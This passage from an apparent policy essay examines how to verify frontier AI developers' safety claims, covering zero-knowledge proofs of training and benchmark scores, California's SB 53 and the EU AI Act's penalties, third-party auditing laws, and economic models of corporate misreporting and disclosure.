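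The system also works only if the verifier can get at least the finished weights, which rules out closed models like GPT-6 Astra. The fast version assumes that developers cannot tamper with a disguised program running on their own computers. The records have to begin when training does, so this method can't settle disputes about existing models. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proofs of training as needing research and development. Liu and Sharma's results, five months later, make the overhead look manageable but leave these problems unsolved.

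Even a perfect proof would only partly verify the claim "trained only on licensed data". It could show that a developer used certain files and no others, but somebody would still have to read the licences. If one of the files contained synthetic text, the proof would not show what data was used to train the model that generated the text.

### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations, so that a company could prove a benchmark score while keeping its weights secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, developed a version for larger language models:

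1. The auditor decides what to measure, and the developer turns the model's design and the measurement into a fixed calculation.
2. The developer commits to the weights. This is like putting them in a sealed envelope, since nobody else can see them but the developer can no longer change them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer can't train the model on them first.
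4. The developer runs the model on the texts and produces a score, together with a proof that the committed weights earned it.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, producing a proof for a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds on one chip. Committing to the weights, which the developer does only once, took another two to three and a half minutes. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up times for separate parts of the calculation, which they measured or estimated using artificial inputs. They did not produce a complete proof for a working model.

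At 131 seconds each, 500 questions of 512 tokens would take about 18 hours on one chip, which is little computing time. But the leading companies' models are probably far larger and may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. *zkLLMPoT* also uses a basic measure of how well a model predicts a given text, which is simpler than judging an answer the model writes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes newer systems that can prove a whole generated answer at once instead of starting again for every token, so this limitation may not last.

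The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a whole training run with the same kind of cryptography is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs 882 seconds for each training step of a network with only 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Repeating a small sample of the steps is therefore a more practical way to check training data.

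A proven score applies only to particular weights, so a company could prove an excellent score for one model and sell access to another, unless it also proved that customers' answers came from the first. *NanoZK* describes a method for proving this, intended for uses where people can wait minutes for a proof, such as medical or legal decisions. Downloadable models are easier to check because anyone can compare the released weights with the commitment. If Meta had committed to the weights of its experimental Maverick, the switch would have been obvious on the day of release.

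Liang and colleagues warn that a proof concerns one stated measure on the texts the auditor chose and should not be read as a general guarantee of safety. A proven refusal rate would still be much better evidence than a number in a system card that readers have to accept on trust. But it would not show whether biologists had tested the model or what they thought of it, so auditors would still need testimony and documents.

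### Who checks compliance with SB 53?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies decide how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. In November, the report recommended that California strengthen how it evaluates models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identified decisions the state has to make early, such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. Detailed frameworks are especially important for catching false reports, because an auditor can't check whether a company kept a vague promise.

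SB 53 does not require an audit, so it has so far relied more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without mandatory outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. LawAI adds that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The Carnegie recommendations would help by improving incident reports, but even better reports can't reveal that a company exaggerated a test in which nothing went wrong.

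Independent auditing of AI developers is still at an early stage. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new profession that audits systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Government institutes also test some models, but developers in the United States generally choose whether to let them in. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. The federation proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they assess.

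California has passed two laws on auditing (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. The approval criteria are due by May 1, 2027, and TNW reports that the state must certify auditors by January 1, 2028. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to be audited. The White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors, but it has no means of enforcement.

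Under SB 813, an audit can count in a company's favour if someone later sues it over harm caused by its AI, though it does not settle the case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but also to look for a lenient auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". To reduce that risk, California could require approved auditors to choose their own samples from the raw test logs and to publish a list of what the company would not let them see.

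California may make audits compulsory. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the auditing laws and recommend by November 16 whether to require independent verification and place auditors inside companies. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on December 7 that a proposed Assure Act would place auditors inside companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An on-site auditor could watch a biological-risk test and check how many biologists took part, instead of reconstructing the test months later from the records the company kept.

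## Would heavier penalties make reports more truthful?

A company tempted to misreport a test result has to weigh what it would gain against the chance of getting caught and the penalty that would follow. In the simplest model, misreporting doesn't pay if

p × L > G

where *p* is the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood, *L* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. A government can therefore deter lies by raising either the penalty or the chance of detection.

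### A $1 million cap and a €600 million cap

If a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion and a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for one false statement is $100,000 under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation and €60 million under the EU's cap of 3% of turnover. If the statement would bring in an extra 20 million in profit, treating dollars and euros as equal, the EU fine would be enough to deter the developer, but the Californian fine would not, even if the developer were certain to get caught.

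A company may also lose the gain when the truth comes out. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, includes this loss, as well as the cost of producing an honest report (*H*) and a false one (*F*). Misreporting then doesn't pay if

p × (G + L) ≥ G + H − F

The paper prints *H* and *F* with their signs swapped, but the version here follows from the paper's assumptions. The two costs matter because a company that reports a test it never ran saves the money it would have spent on running it. The last row of the table assumes both reports cost the same.

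| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €600 million |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance of detection | $100,000 | €60 million |
| Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 20 million | Over 100%, so impossible | 3.3% |
| The same, if the company also loses the gain | 95% | 3.2% |

These are maximum fines. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of its maximum, the chance of detection would have to be about a third to deter false reports. California could fine several violations separately, but at a 10% chance of detection it would need more than 200 to have the same effect. A higher cap would therefore make a real difference in California, whereas the EU would probably gain more from catching more false reports than from raising its cap.

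A developer that lies risks more than fines. Customers may leave, and staff who learn that executives changed their results may resign or go to the attorney general. Investors may sue, although such suits are slow and often fail. Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs*, studied 654 investor suits over companies' statements about their earnings. Courts dismissed 53% of them, the median settlement was $9.5 million, and the suits that survived took nearly four years on average.

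But honestly reporting a bad result also drives customers away. Suppose admitting the result would cost the developer €100 million in profit, while an exposed lie would cost it €200 million in profit plus the maximum EU fine of €600 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is €80 million, so lying is still cheaper. Lying has the higher expected cost only if the chance of detection exceeds 12.5%.

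### Does a written record keep companies honest?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they propose what developers should report about the models they use internally. They argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in such reports, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later turns out to be false. They concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, and that a developer could understate its models' risks.

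That concession largely undermines the argument. A written record helps to prove a case only after somebody has found evidence that contradicts the record. If such evidence has a 2% chance of emerging, and the record raises the chance of then proving the case from 50% to 100%, the overall chance of a penalty rises only from 1% to 2%. Workado's written claim was easy to disprove because the students' results were public, but the evidence about an internal model is mostly in the company's own logs.

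The company also chooses what to put in the record. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a record alone provides "answerability, not accountability", because someone must also be able to impose a consequence. Charnock and colleagues' claim would be more convincing if outsiders regularly compared the reports with the logs. They cite a step in that direction, a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models.

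### Saying less

The main objection to heavier penalties is that companies can avoid them without becoming more honest. If the law punishes only false statements, a developer can replace "At least ten outside biologists test every model" with "We consult outside experts where appropriate." Zhu found that companies were already weakening their frameworks, mostly before any law could penalise violations of those frameworks, so heavier penalties might speed this up.

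Heavier penalties might also make honest companies disclose less. Suppose a company that publishes an optional set of test results has a 5% chance of making a careless error and being fined €60 million for it. Publishing then has an expected cost of €3 million, while leaving the results out costs nothing. An exception for reasonable mistakes reduces this problem, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on it.

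A truthful disclosure can also expose a company to other lawsuits. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer may rationally prefer breaking California's training-data law to publishing information that helps copyright owners sue. The law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation could be much smaller than the damages in a copyright case.

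### When silence looks like bad news

A classic reply to this objection from economics is Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. In the model, buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds, so he does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

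Suppose five developers have models that refuse 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of dangerous requests. If none of them publishes its rate, readers who know the range will assume the average, about 85%, for each. The three best developers can improve their reputations by publishing. Readers then assume that the two silent ones average 70%, so the developer with 80% publishes as well. Only the worst developer is left, and readers can infer its rate from its silence.

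Milgrom's argument depends on effective rules against lying. If the worst developer could claim 99% without being punished, a truthful claim of 99% would be weak evidence, and the best developer would have less reason to publish. Heavier penalties for false statements could therefore lead to fuller reports, provided that readers know the company has the information, can verify what it publishes, and care about it.

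Readers of a system card often don't know which tests a company has run. Suppose four out of ten developers got good results on a biological test, two got bad results and four never ran it. If only those with good results publish, a silent developer has just a one-in-three chance of hiding a bad result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller who stays silent about a bad result looks the same as one who stays silent about an inconclusive result. Rivals and journalists quickly noticed that Grok 4 had no card, but a single missing result in a 200-page card is much harder to spot.

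Readers also usually can't verify who tested a model, and many may not care, since Chae and colleagues found that openly available models with thorough cards were hardly more popular than others. Even people with a reason to care often draw the wrong conclusion when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could reveal or hide it, but not lie, and another had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. In theory, players should have revealed every number except the lowest. In fact, they hid low numbers, and many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden.

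The researchers report in a VoxEU article that telling guessers how often players with each number had stayed silent improved the guesses and led players to disclose more. The public has no such statistics about AI developers, but the EU's AI Office could compile some by comparing developers' confidential reports with their published ones. Without naming any developers, it could then announce, for example, that most of those that published no biological results had found a problem.

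Companies can also withhold information because it would hurt their whole industry. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) cites the theory that even makers of less harmful cigarettes kept quiet about long-term harm because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI companies could have a similar reason to avoid discussing a risk that all their models share. But so far, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some alarming results.

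### What investor lawsuits did to company forecasts

Earnings forecasts provide evidence on how companies respond to this kind of liability. American companies can choose whether to publish these forecasts, and investors can sue if the forecasts mislead them. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined companies involved in 827 class actions filed from 1996 to 2005. After being sued, the companies issued fewer forecasts, and those they did issue were vaguer and covered shorter periods.

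Billings and colleagues compared companies sued between 2001 and 2015 with similar companies that had not been sued. They found the same overall decline, but it did not extend to bad news. The sued companies forecast good news less often and later, but warned of bad news more often and earlier. A similar change in system cards would mean fewer boasts and more admissions of problems, which would be an improvement.

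Companies that get sued may differ from others in ways that also affect their forecasts. A study by Joel Houston and three colleagues partly avoids this problem by using a 1999 court ruling that made investor suits harder to win in California and eight other western states. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), they compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones elsewhere. The two groups had issued forecasts about equally often before the ruling. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. When a Supreme Court decision reversed the change in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again, so the threat of lawsuits had apparently led companies to issue more of them.

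Some evidence still supports executives' preference for saying little. *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) found that among companies sued by investors after Congress reformed such suits in 1995, those that had disclosed more were more likely to settle.

The lesson may not carry over to chatbots. Bad earnings come out within months whatever a company says, and investors often sue over the lack of a warning, as they did in 43% of the suits that Billings and colleagues studied. A bad biological-risk result may never come out, so an AI developer has less to gain by warning people early.

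### Requiring disclosure and protecting it

Lawmakers could respond to silence by requiring specific content, as the EU does for training data. Leaving out a required result would then break the law, and readers could compare companies more easily. But a company can disclose only what it knows. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) found, in a theoretical model, that companies investigate risks less when they must publish the results. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. A law could prevent this by requiring specific tests as well as the report, though those tests might soon be out of date.

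Mandatory disclosures also need enforcement. Shen and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration checked products at random in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Another option is to protect companies that report bad results candidly. Suppose testers find that a model gave useful help with a pathogen in 3 of 50 attempts. If a plaintiff could use that finding as evidence of negligence, the company's lawyers might not want it written down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies already suppress findings after cyberattacks for this reason. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested "safe harbours", which protect companies from liability under certain conditions.

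If companies gain immunity by confessing to a false report, people harmed by a model could lose their right to compensation, and a company might treat a confession as permission to release a dangerous product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving blanket immunity to companies that certify compliance with a standard. Under a better, narrower rule, a company that promptly corrects its own report could receive a lower penalty for the original error but would still have to pay for any harm the model caused.

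### Who should pay, sign and check?

SB 53's ban on false statements and the EU's fines both take fault into account, so they can spare a careful company that makes an honest mistake. However, officials may then have to show what the company knew or should have known. Strict liability, which applies without fault, would make cases simpler. But if it applied to every error in a report, even careful companies would have a strong reason to publish as little as possible.

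In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, strict liability for the harm a product causes makes companies indifferent about revealing risks, since they pay for the harm either way. Compulsory disclosure then has the same result as voluntary disclosure, whereas under negligence rules it still discourages testing. This is a good argument for strict liability, but the model fits chatbots imperfectly. A family may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused a death, and a developer could go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe.

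Governments could also require an executive to sign each system card, as US law has required chief executives to do for financial reports since 2002. Shareholders pay for a company's fines, but an executive who was personally liable would have a reason to check how many biologists had tested the model. Executives might, however, sign only vague reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name a person responsible for each important decision, but they would judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that the record could protect someone whose reasonable choice turned out badly. They compare a person judged by outcomes to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

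Licensing evaluators would aim to raise the chance of detection. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 10% to 15% would make lying more expensive than honesty without a larger fine. Evaluators could also catch honest mistakes before publication, which would give careful companies less reason to stay silent. But strict licensing rules could keep out new evaluators in a field that has few of them, and a licence does not make an evaluator independent of the company that pays it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US barred accounting firms from auditing and consulting for the same client. A government could go further with AI by choosing the evaluators itself and charging developers for their work, so that no evaluator would lose a client by reporting a bad result.
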